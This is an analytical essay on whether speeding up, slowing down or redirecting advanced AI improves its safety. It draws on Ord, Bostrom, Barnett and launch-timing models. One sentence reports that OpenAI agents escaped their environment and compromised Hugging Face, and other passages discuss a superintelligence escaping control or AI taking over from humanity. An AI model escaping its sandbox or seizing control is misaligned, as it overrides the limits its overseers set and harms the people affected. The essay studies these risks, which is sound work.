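# Accelerating, Delaying or Redirecting AI: Is Timing the Right Lever for AI Safety?

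## What it means to accelerate, delay or redirect AI

People who want advanced artificial intelligence to go well disagree about whether it should come sooner or later and, more broadly, about which actions would most improve the outcome. A government, a company or a single researcher can try to change when advanced AI arrives, but also what kind of AI people build, who builds it, how people use it, and which other technologies exist when it arrives.

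*Advanced AI* loosely means systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. OpenAI uses a narrower term, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), for AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The essay *Differential technological development* describes *superintelligence* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential, and many researchers fear that a misaligned superintelligence would pose one.

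In late 2026, the timing of AI is a practical political issue. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, counts more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies who have signed a letter asking the US government to back tools for pacing automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want Congress to ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Others think pace is the wrong thing to focus on. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's benefits and harms come from its deployment, so the speed of development matters less than it seems to. The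 economist Daron Acemoglu, in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), wants democratic institutions to choose AI's direction. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the head of a company that is currently winning the race set the pace.

### What would have happened anyway

The *default trajectory* is what would happen without the intervention under discussion. To *accelerate* AI is to make a given level of capability arrive earlier than it would on the default trajectory, and to *delay* AI is to make it arrive later. To *redirect* AI is to change the order in which technologies arrive, what kind of AI people build, who builds it or how people use it, whether or not the timing of AI capabilities also changes.

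Suppose a company finishes a model in March instead of September by renting twice as many chips. The company has its model six months earlier, but if a rival would have reached the same level in April, the world gets that capability only one month earlier.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.) A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Every claim to have sped AI up or slowed it down similarly depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

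The default covers everything that other companies and governments would do anyway, including any slowdown they would bring about without help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures from this kind of baseline in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which models the best time to launch AGI. If AGI would become available in five years by default, an entry of minus 3.7 years means a launch 1.3 years from now.

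Redirecting AI can mean changing how a business uses it. Suppose a bank wants AI in its customer service. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* describes two ways a business can do this. It can replace its staff, which brings in revenue sooner, or redesign their work and training around the new tools, which takes more time and thought but preserves jobs. The bank can choose either option without any change to the models or when they become available.

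The claim that redirecting AI is better than delaying it means little until someone names the new direction, because people who rank direction above speed may have quite different directions in mind. Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* (2026) recounts that Acemoglu and the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson have proposed a "pro-worker" programme for AI, which includes changes to the tax treatment of labour. Global Times' *US AI 'speed debate' should overcome Cold War mentality* puts direction above pace because it objects to Washington treating AI as a contest with China, a subject in which Global Times, as a Chinese state newspaper, has an obvious stake.

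"Slowing down" also has several meanings. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) uses the phrase for a general loss of speed, such as a fall in funding would cause, for a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other ones, and for a halt to certain categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only the first is a fairly pure delay. Moving researchers from one kind of system to another redirects AI, and might not change the overall pace. Halting one category partly delays AI and partly redirects it, since it holds back a particular kind of system while the rest of the field continues.

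### Which date?

*Absolute timing* is the calendar date at which a technology arrives. *Relative timing* is whether it arrives before or after some other technology. If two technologies both arrived ten years early, their absolute timing would change but their relative timing would not. In a 2002 passage that *Differential technological development* reprints, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. He argued that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and the building of defences against it, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

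In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord imagines moving the whole "internal clock of civilisation" forward by a year. He calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "a different kind of intervention". When the aim is to bring risk-reducing technologies forward relative to risk-increasing ones, this second intervention is usually called differential technology development.

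A single technology also has more than one date. The *capability date* is when a system able to do something first exists; the *deployment date* is when people put it to use at scale. Bostrom writes the launch time as a sum:

T = T_agi + T_pause

T_agi is the time until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and T_pause is any further wait that its owners choose. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy shortens T_agi and then pauses before launch, because safety researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. Someone who accepts that argument wants AGI to be ready sooner than the default but deployed only after a deliberate wait, so asking them whether AI should come "sooner or later" will not get a useful answer.

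Companies can slow the release of AI without slowing its development, or the reverse. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Elon Musk has suggested this as a general policy, saying that research will probably not slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that companies could also stop building anything more powerful tomorrow while everyone kept using the chatbots they already have.

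Deployment takes years even after release. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) gathers figures for 2025. In one survey, 88 per cent of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function, but use of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) was in single digits in almost every function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of working hours by August of that year. Firms have to connect models to their own data and reorganise work, much as factory owners had to redesign their plants around electric motors long after electricity existed. These figures are more than a year old and will have risen, though probably not by enough to close the gap.

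A company may use a model internally to help build its successor before the public can use it. Anthropic has therefore adopted a separate rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, as Tech Trenches describes. Internal use can also cause harm. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment is consistent with this only if "deployment" includes a developer's internal use. Under that definition, the capability date and the first deployment date can be very close together, which leaves less time to act between them.

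### When it will come, when it should come, and what to do

When powerful AI will arrive is a question of forecasting. When it should arrive is a question of evaluation, which depends on values as well as facts. What a given actor should do is a choice of *lever*, meaning something an actor can do that changes the outcome.

Forecasts vary widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent. In the July 2026 podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. These forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones, and AI may not automate AI research and transform the world in the same year. Mowshowitz also notes that a collective slowdown would lengthen the timelines, so a published forecast may already include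 some chance of one. Estimating what a slowdown would achieve requires removing that chance from the forecast.

An evaluation can favour a date later or earlier than the forecast. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Bostrom's models often favour a launch earlier than the default. They count only the interests of people who already exist, many of whom will die of age or disease during a long wait. Bostrom warns in his opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors affect which timeline would be best all things considered.

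Neither answer determines what a person should do. An engineer at a firm that makes DNA to order might think superintelligence should come ten years later than it will, but have no influence over AI companies or Congress. She can still improve the software that stops customers from ordering the genes of a dangerous virus, which would help against anyone who used AI to design one, whether in 2028 or 2040. Her best action doesn't involve changing when superintelligence arrives, even though she still thinks it should come later.

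Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, say that slowing AI should not be taken lightly, because AI might bring cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want the United States to start "low-regret" preparations now, meaning policies that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown. They think the right preparation might let AI both advance faster and spread more widely than it does today. Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) similarly separates pacing AI from regulating its safety. Someone can want models to pass safety tests but see no need to control the speed of progress, while an opponent of substantive safety rules might still want a slower pace because it gives defenders time to react and makes a later crackdown less likely.

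### Comparing levers

The usual way to compare levers is to multiply the size of the effect by its feasibility:

expected improvement ≈ (added probability of success) × (improvement if it succeeds)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ten-year delay would cut existential risk by 4 percentage points, and the engineer's letters to Congress would raise the chance of such a delay by one in a million. Her letters would then reduce the expected risk by 0.04 × 0.000001, or 4 in 100 million. Better screening software would cut the risk by only 0.05 percentage points if the industry adopted it, but a year of her work would raise the chance of adoption by one in a hundred. That year would reduce the expected risk by 5 in a million, 125 times as much as the letters. A senator whose support would raise the chance of the delay by one in a hundred would reduce the expected risk by 4 in 10,000,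 which is 80 times the reduction from the engineer's year on the software. The engineer and the senator could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still be right to make different choices.

The comparison is also made at the margin, which means it measures the effect of one more year of work or one more dollar, given what other people are already doing. If a hundred engineers were already working on the screening software, one more might raise the chance of adoption by only one in ten thousand, and her year of work would then be worth about as much as her letters.

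The formula assumes that failure does no harm, which is often false. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. When an intervention could be botched, the formula must also subtract the probability of that outcome times its harm.

Bostrom compares T_agi with T_pause on both factors. T_agi is hard to change because it depends on technical difficulty and on investment in a fiercely competitive market. A pause just before launch may be more a matter of deliberate choice, and a small change in its length plausibly affects the outcome more than an equal change in T_agi. The point about feasibility seems weaker than the point about the size of the effect, because competition continues after a model is finished. 80,000 Hours observes that every week a company holds back, its rivals can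 release something better and take its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the same reason why no laboratory can slow down alone. A late pause may be quite feasible for a government or a group of companies but almost impossible for one firm.

People can also apply uneven standards of feasibility. Grace complained in 2022 that people worried about AI would attempt enormously hard technical problems but dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. Her long list of mostly mundane levers includes persuading funders, restricting the supply of computing power, moving researchers to safer projects and changing what journals publish, with different people best placed to do each. She also points to valuable technologies that societies have held back. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s,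 while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year, and many countries have left human cloning alone without any explicit agreement between them. These cases make it hard to believe that economic value alone makes a technology unstoppable, though they are weaker evidence about AI, which has far more money behind it than cloning ever had. That difference does not affect Grace's further point that people tend to treat a rule as worthless if it would not stop every dangerous project, even though a rule that stopped half of them for two years would have some finite value that one could try to estimate.

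## What a pure change of date is worth in the long run

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord works out the value of moving civilisation's whole future forward, so that advanced AI and everything after it come a year early. The chapter appears in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future matter enormously. Ord concludes that a one-year shift is worth very little compared with a small change in the chance that humanity survives, and that it may make the future slightly worse.

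### The future as an area under a curve

Ord plots time along the horizontal axis and the value that humanity produces per year on the vertical axis. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the happiness in the world at that moment minus the suffering. Other people can put knowledge, art or equality into the measure. If v(t) is the value per year at time t, and the future lasts τ years, the total value of the future is the area under the curve:

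V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average value per year. An intervention replaces the default trajectory with a new one, and its value is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

The method only works if value can be added up, at least roughly, and each part of it belongs to a particular time. Many theories of population ethics allow this, including the one that totals everybody's wellbeing. A theory that judges the future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because one century's contribution would then depend on who lived in the others. Ord also leaves out any part of morality that doesn't concern value. For example, the graph doesn't include any wrong a company does by imposing superintelligence on people who never agreed to it.

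### Sliding the curve by a year

An advancement slides the whole future curve to the left by some time δt. Ord finds its value by dividing the future into three pieces. For a one-year advancement, piece A is the coming year, and piece B is everything from then until humanity's default end. Piece C is the extra year humanity would have if it lasted a little past that end. The default future is worth A + B.

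Suppose first that something outside human control fixes the date of the end, such as the sun burning out or a large asteroid. Economists call this an *exogenous* end. The advanced civilisation skips A, goes through B a year early, and has time for C before the end comes. It therefore gains C and loses A:

δV = C − A ≈ (v_τ − v₀) × δt

In this formula, v₀ is the value per year now and v_τ is the value per year at the end. Humanity gets a year at the final level, which could be far higher, instead of a year at today's level.

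The end might instead come from progress itself. Imagine an invention so destructive that humanity dies out soon after anyone discovers it. An advancement brings that discovery forward with everything else, so the end is *endogenous*, and the civilisation never reaches C. Only B is left:

δV = −A ≈ −v₀ × δt

People reach every good thing a year sooner, but in total they lose the value of one present-day year. In an essay for Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

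If value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the approximations are accurate to within 5 per cent for advancements of up to a year. They would be less accurate if AI made life several times better within a single year, because v₀ would then poorly describe the year skipped. But even a one-year advancement is a very large intervention. Ord thinks it might take something like the work of everyone alive for a year, and he expects real opportunities to produce advancements of days.

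A delay slides the curve to the right, which makes δt negative and reverses the signs. It adds a stretch at roughly today's level. If the end date is fixed, humanity loses an equally long stretch at the final level, but if the end date moves too, it loses nothing. A small delay is therefore good in almost exactly the cases where a small advancement is bad, and the arithmetic provides no reason to favour caution for its own sake.

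All of this assumes that v₀, the value of the present year, is positive. Someone who believes that the suffering of animals in factory farms outweighs everything good in human life would make it negative, and would then see skipping a year as an improvement even if the end came sooner.

### Changes that grow with the length of the future

Unlike the two formulas for an advancement, the formulas for the other changes Ord considers include the length of the future, τ. A *speed-up* permanently multiplies the pace of progress by a factor γ_t, so that humanity might achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* adds a fixed amount, δv, to the value of every future year. An *enhancement* multiplies the value of every future year by a factor γ_v. An intervention can also multiply humanity's chance of surviving a near-term existential risk by a factor γ_p. Raising that chance from 80 to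 81 per cent, for instance, gives a factor of 81/80, or 1.0125.

The table applies the formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years. Its value per year is 1 now, 10 at the end and 8 on average, so the whole future is worth 8 million.

| Change | Value of the change | In the example | Grows with the length of the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advancement, end date fixed | (v_τ − v₀) δt | +9 | No |
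| One-year advancement, end comes forward | −v₀ δt | −1 | No |
| Speed-up of 0.1%, end date fixed | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ_t) τ | about +2,000 | Yes |
| Speed-up of 0.1%, end comes forward | −v̄ (1 − 1/γ_t) τ | about −8,000 | Yes |
| Gain of 0.01 a year | δv τ | +10,000 | Yes |
| Enhancement of 0.1% | (γ_v − 1) v̄ τ | +8,000 | Yes |
| Chance of survival multiplied by 1.001 | (γ_p − 1) v̄ τ | +8,000 | Yes |

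If the same future lasted ten million years, the advancement would still be worth 9 at best, but the improvement in survival would be worth 80,000. In the million-year case, advancing everything by one year with a fixed end is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by about one part in 900,000. Ord reaches nearly the same figure for a typical species lifetime of a million years, and thinks a one-in-a-million improvement in survival looks much easier to achieve than advancing everything by a year.

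Ord notes an exception for the case where value per year grows exponentially until the very end. An advancement would then make every future moment better by the same proportion, as an enhancement does. At 2 per cent annual growth, bringing everything forward by a year would add 2 per cent to the value of each later year. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long, because a civilisation spreading through space gains resources roughly in proportion to the volume it has reached. That volume grows with the cube of time, which eventually falls far behind exponential growth.

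The large numbers in the table also apply only to changes that would never have happened otherwise. Ord points out that farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. Likewise, if an AI laboratory makes a discovery that its rivals would soon have made, it has produced at most an advancement, however much the discovery speeds up science. The same problem applies to gains and enhancements, since most discoveries and social improvements would have come eventually. It mostly doesn't apply to preventing extinction, because nobody can reverse extinction later.

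### Bostrom's earlier argument

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made a similar comparison two decades earlier. It starts with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If people instead ran as computer simulations powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second. To a utilitarian, bringing settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

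Bostrom then compares this with the risk that settlement never happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1 per cent of a billion. Any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. The vast number of people makes an earlier start more valuable, but it raises the value of survival by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison between the length of the delay and the length of the future.

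Bostrom allows an exception for people who hold a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of those who already exist. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, each existing person would lose about 40 years of life on average through extinction. That would be a terrible disaster, but on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit, perhaps because new technology stops ageing, they have a great deal to gain both from avoiding extinction and from faster technological progress. A person-affecting utilitarian must then weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom examines this trade-off in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

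*Astronomical Waste* treats faster progress as good but less important than safety, whereas Ord's analysis leaves open whether it is good at all. Ord says this is partly because Bostrom had in mind a *temporary* advancement, which brings forward humanity's growth but not its long decline as the stars burn out. Such an advancement is worth (v_e − v₀) × δt, where v_e is the value per year when the effect wears off. This value is greatest if the effect lasts exactly until humanity's peak, and it doesn't depend on whether humanity's end date is fixed.

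### Which kinds of progress?

People who campaign for progress usually point to history, in which science, technology and better values have made lives longer, freer and richer. In an essay for Forethought, Ord accepts the history but replies that it can't settle whether progress also brings humanity's end closer. Faster progress wouldn't change when a supervolcano erupts, but it would probably bring forward nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or a gradual decline into bureaucracy. Extinction caused by misaligned AI clearly belongs with this second group. Economic models often hide the problem by assuming an infinite future, in which there is always another, better year to bring forward, an assumption Ord compares to a Ponzi scheme whose debts never fall due.

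He says explicitly that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He concludes that its advocates should either show that faster progress would not bring the end forward, or consider which kinds of progress to advance. The second option is awkward for them, because if advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some things would help, then advancing the rest is probably worse than advancing everything. The areas that are harmful to advance might include technology and economic growth, and the helpful ones might include moral progress and better institutions.

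A real acceleration of AI would bring it forward relative to the institutions and defences people need to manage it, so it would not be a uniform advancement. Ord argues that such uneven effects may seem secondary but can grow with the length of the future, whereas the direct effect of an advancement does not. In the example, if advancing defensive technology by a year also improves the chance of survival by one part in 100,000, that improvement is worth 80, roughly nine times the most that the year itself could be worth.

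Advocates of progress can reply that the direct effect is still likely to be positive. With a one-year advancement, humanity always loses a present-day year but gains a final year only if the end date is fixed. If p is the probability that it is fixed, the expected value of the advancement is p × v_τ − v₀. In the example, this is positive if p is above 10 per cent. Ord gives the same threshold in a footnote to the Forethought essay and calls the approach promising.

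The blog post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably concentrated in one place, badly governed and short-lived. It concludes that most of the value lies in futures that end from outside causes, so people should act as if they were in one of those. It also acknowledges that slowing down would be better if self-destruction were 15 times as likely as an end from outside causes, but futures that ended from outside causes held only 10 times as much value.

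That comparison of total values doesn't quite fit Ord's model. In a future that ends in self-destruction, an advancement loses one present-day year, whether the future would have lasted a century or a billion years. The overall result therefore depends on how good the final year would be in a future with a fixed end. At odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end, that year would need to be more than 16 times as good as the present one for an advancement to be worthwhile. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's population figures might think this very likely, unless the civilisation fades to almost nothing before its end. The case for expecting a small benefit from a uniform advancement therefore seems stronger than the blog post suggests. But the benefit is still tiny, and the post also raises a more serious worry, that people who hurry reflect less and do sloppier work. In the worked example, lowering the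 chance of survival by little more than one part in a million would cancel the whole benefit.

Another argument for growth is that the world is more stable when the economy grows by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Ord finds this plausible, but points out that it supports raising growth from 2 per cent and may count against raising it from 5. He also grants that progress can be better than stagnation even if it eventually ends in disaster. So someone could want to protect science from collapse and still see no reason to speed it up.

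### When an earlier date skips some danger

Ord's formula for the case where an advancement also brings humanity's end forward assumes that humanity's chance of reaching each later stage of development stays the same. Ord warns that a different assumption could make the advancement good again. For example, if each year at the present level of technology carries some chance of catastrophe, a civilisation that skips a year at this level also skips that year's risk, even if all later dangers arrive a year early.

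This can matter far more than the direct effect of the date. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity destroys itself in the coming year, skipping that year multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.001. In the worked example, this increase is worth about 8,000, whereas the same advancement was worth −1 under the earlier assumption.

Which assumption is right depends on the danger. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The yearly chance of nuclear war is an example, if better technology or institutions would eventually remove it. A *transition risk* comes once, with a new technology. If the first superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control whenever people build it, building it a year earlier doesn't reduce that chance, and rushing may well increase it.

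Faster progress could protect humanity from natural disasters sooner, but this would avoid only a little risk. According to Ord's notes to the Forethought essay, the fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. Getting full protection a year sooner would be worth at most about 80 in the example. That is still more than the direct value of the advancement, but progress seems to be introducing much larger risks of its own.

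*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) argues that faster development typically lowers total risk, partly by cutting the time spent at each level of technology. The 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) finds that the growth rate that minimises risk may easily be high. *AI acceleration*, from a pro-progress newsletter, uses their work to suggest that faster AI may be safer, much as driving quickly through a dangerous neighbourhood is better than lingering there. The comparison suits state risks but suits transition risks much less well, because driving too fast can itself cause a crash.

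### Do the effects last?

One objection to any argument about a million years of consequences is that nobody's actions have effects for that long. If a discovery comes a year early, the advantage may fade as other bottlenecks take over, and after a few centuries the world might look the same as it would have anyway. Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines a related worry, that distant effects are so hard to predict that decisions should rest mainly on near-term considerations.

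By Ord's formula for a temporary advancement, a one-year advancement is worth 2 if its effect disappears after 200 years, when value per year has risen from 1 to 3. That value is small but positive, and it no longer depends on how humanity ends. People who think that effects fade therefore have some reason to favour ordinary progress, and less reason to fear that it does hidden harm in the distant future.

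The objection applies much less to preventing extinction. Extinction is permanent, so the benefit of preventing it lasts for as long as humanity then survives. That benefit is short-lived only if something else would soon have killed everyone anyway. It may also be very small if no available action changes the probability of extinction much, but that is a doubt about what people can achieve, not about how long the effect would last.

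The comparison also depends on giving distant years full weight, whereas economists usually give less weight to later benefits. Ord accepts some reasons for discounting money, since a dollar is worth less to the richer people of the future, but his curve already measures value rather than money. He would model the risk that humanity won't be there to enjoy a benefit directly. He rejects the remaining reason for discounting, a bare preference for things to happen sooner. In experiments, people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as future generations.

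Even a small discount rate would change the ranking. Suppose people discount value itself by 1 per cent a year, and the discounted average level of value is 2. The whole future is then worth about 200, the same as 100 undiscounted years at that level. Bringing everything forward by a year adds 1 per cent, or 2, but loses a present-day year worth 1, so the net gain is about 1. Multiplying the chance of survival by 1.001 adds only 0.2. It hardly matters whether the end of humanity, a million years from now, also moves, because value that far away counts for almost nothing.

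Ord answers in the Forethought essay that this would be a poor defence of progress. If faster progress makes the future worse overall, the person who discounts is defending it only because society cares too little about those who will bear the losses. This argument should trouble anyone who sees progress as a gift to later generations. It won't persuade someone who openly cares less about people the further away in time they are, and such a person has no reason to accept the ranking in the table.

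### Would an AI takeover destroy the value of the future?

People who favour delaying AI often start from Bostrom's argument that even a slight reduction in existential risk outweighs a long delay. They add that more time for safety research would reduce the risk from AI, and conclude that the world should wait. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett rejects this reasoning. He argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation to create anything of value, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity could go on to settle the galaxy, and their lives might be worth as much as human ones.

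Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species. He compares AI replacing humans to one generation replacing the next, since everyone alive eventually dies in that case too. He still thinks being replaced by AI would be a disaster for the people killed. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that AI systems would have no conscious experiences or would cause enormous suffering, but he complains that advocates of delay seldom make that argument. Critics answer that AI systems probably won't care about what humans value, and that shared biology and culture give people much better grounds for trusting their descendants.

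We can use Ord's framework to estimate how much this dispute matters. He treats the value of the future after an existential catastrophe as roughly zero. Let r be the value of a future run by AI systems that had taken over, divided by the value of a human one. The improvement in survival that was worth 8,000 in the example is now worth 8,000 × (1 − r). If r is one half, it is still worth 4,000. It falls to 9, the most that a one-year advancement could be worth, only when r reaches about 0.999. If r is above 1, preventing the takeover makes the future worse by this measure.

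An impartial utilitarian who is persuaded by Barnett therefore has little reason to care about the date itself. Unless the two futures have almost exactly the same expected value, the difference between them matters far more than a year's change in timing. That difference depends on what kind of minds would inherit the future and what they would do with it. Barnett responds that attempts to shape the values of distant AI systems may have no lasting effect, like other attempts to steer the far future. One reply is that the generation that first builds AGI has unusual influence over what follows, particularly if its successors' values become locked in.

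If the distant effects do turn out to be negligible, only the effect on people alive now remains, and Barnett thinks delay looks harmful to them. He imagines that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, or 680 million in all, which is around 8 per cent of the world's population. On these figures, more existing people would die because of the pause than it could be expected to save. However, the calculation assumes that AI-enabled medicine would have saved all of those people from the first year onwards. If it would have saved only a quarter of them, the pause would lead to the deaths of about 2 per cent of the population, and a pause that cut the risk by three percentage points could be expected to save more existing people than that.

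## Models of the best arrival date

Barnett's calculation compares a ten-year pause with no pause. Other researchers have asked how long the best wait would be. In their models, the danger of launching superintelligence shrinks while people wait, but the harm from waiting grows. The best date is the one after which another year of waiting would do more harm than good. It can be today or several decades away, depending mostly on which harms from waiting the model includes.

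### The slope and the step

State risk adds to humanity's total risk steadily over time, while the transition risk of superintelligence is added all at once, at launch. Waiting gives alignment researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but state risk keeps accumulating in the meantime. The models assume that state risk stops accumulating after a successful launch, because an aligned superintelligence could prevent wars, stop engineered diseases and deflect asteroids. Without that assumption, there would be no safety reason to launch in these models.

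In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimates how likely an existential catastrophe would be if someone built a superintelligence immediately. With no alignment work at all, he thinks the probability might be 90 per cent or more. Toby Ord had estimated the risk from AI at 10 per cent for the whole century, but Ord assumed that people would work hard to reduce it. McAleese settles on 50 per cent, between the two, and guesses that each year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He was writing a few months before ChatGPT came out, when GPT-3 was still his example of a capable system, so his numbers are best read as an illustration from that time.

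McAleese's rule is to compare the one percentage point of risk that a year's wait removes with the risk it adds. He puts the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent per year. If natural disasters were the only other threat, a year's wait would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Dangers that people create are much larger, and he worries especially about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Both could bring transition risks of their own, and if humanity waited long enough, it would have to face them without a superintelligence's help. If all these dangers together added more than about one percentage point a year, his rule would favour speeding AI up.

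The rule slightly overstates the harm from waiting. A catastrophe during the wait destroys a future that had only an even chance of going well, so an extra 1 per cent risk of catastrophe lowers the chance of a good outcome by half a percentage point. On McAleese's numbers, waiting at first improves the chance of a good outcome as long as the other risks are below 2 per cent a year. This limit falls towards 1 per cent as AI becomes safer.

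### Maximising humanity's chance of survival

A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom calls minimalist, makes this correction. Its only aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good future. Let h be the background risk of extinction per year and p(t) the risk of catastrophe if someone launches a superintelligence at time t. Humanity must first survive until t, and then the launch must go well:

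P(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The best date is where this product stops rising, which happens when

−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) = h

Here p′(t) is the yearly change in the risk, which is negative while the risk is falling. The left side is therefore the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of a successful launch. If another year of research would raise that chance from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional improvement of 2.5 per cent, waiting is worthwhile if the background risk for that year is below about 2.5 per cent.

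Suppose the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by the same proportion every year, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). Humanity should then launch once the risk has fallen to h / (h + r), where h is the yearly background risk. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a century, humanity should launch after about 38 years, when the launch risk is about 0.9 per cent. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, it should launch after about 17 years, at a risk of 8.7 per cent. These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows either rate.

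The best waiting time also depends on the shape of the risk curve. McAleese's risk also starts at 50 per cent, but it falls by one percentage point a year until it reaches zero. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, under Binder's condition humanity should wait the full 50 years, three times as long as on the other curve, because McAleese's risk keeps falling at the same rate throughout.

If the background risk, h, never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence, because waiting forever would mean certain extinction. However, people could also use the wait to reduce h, by getting rid of nuclear weapons or improving defences against pandemics. If they succeeded, the best date would move later.

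The formula also applies to an actor that cares about something narrower than humanity. Suppose a government sees a 1 per cent yearly chance that a nuclear war will destroy it, while the yearly risk to humanity is only 0.1 per cent. The government would launch at a risk of 8.7 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was ten times smaller. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. A technique that cut the launch risk from 15 to 8 per cent might persuade the government to launch at once, and humanity would lose the chance of a much safer launch later. The technique is harmful only if the government would otherwise have kept waiting. If the risk was already falling by 10 per cent a year, the government would have launched at 8.7 per cent about five years later, and the technique would have made the launch slightly safer.

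### The patient who may not survive the surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. Their background risk includes cancer, heart disease and old age, which are far more likely to kill them than asteroids are. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes.

Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live for a few more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She may want to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease may kill her if she waits too long.

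His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence's medicine kept everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. A launch that carries a risk x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if

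(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

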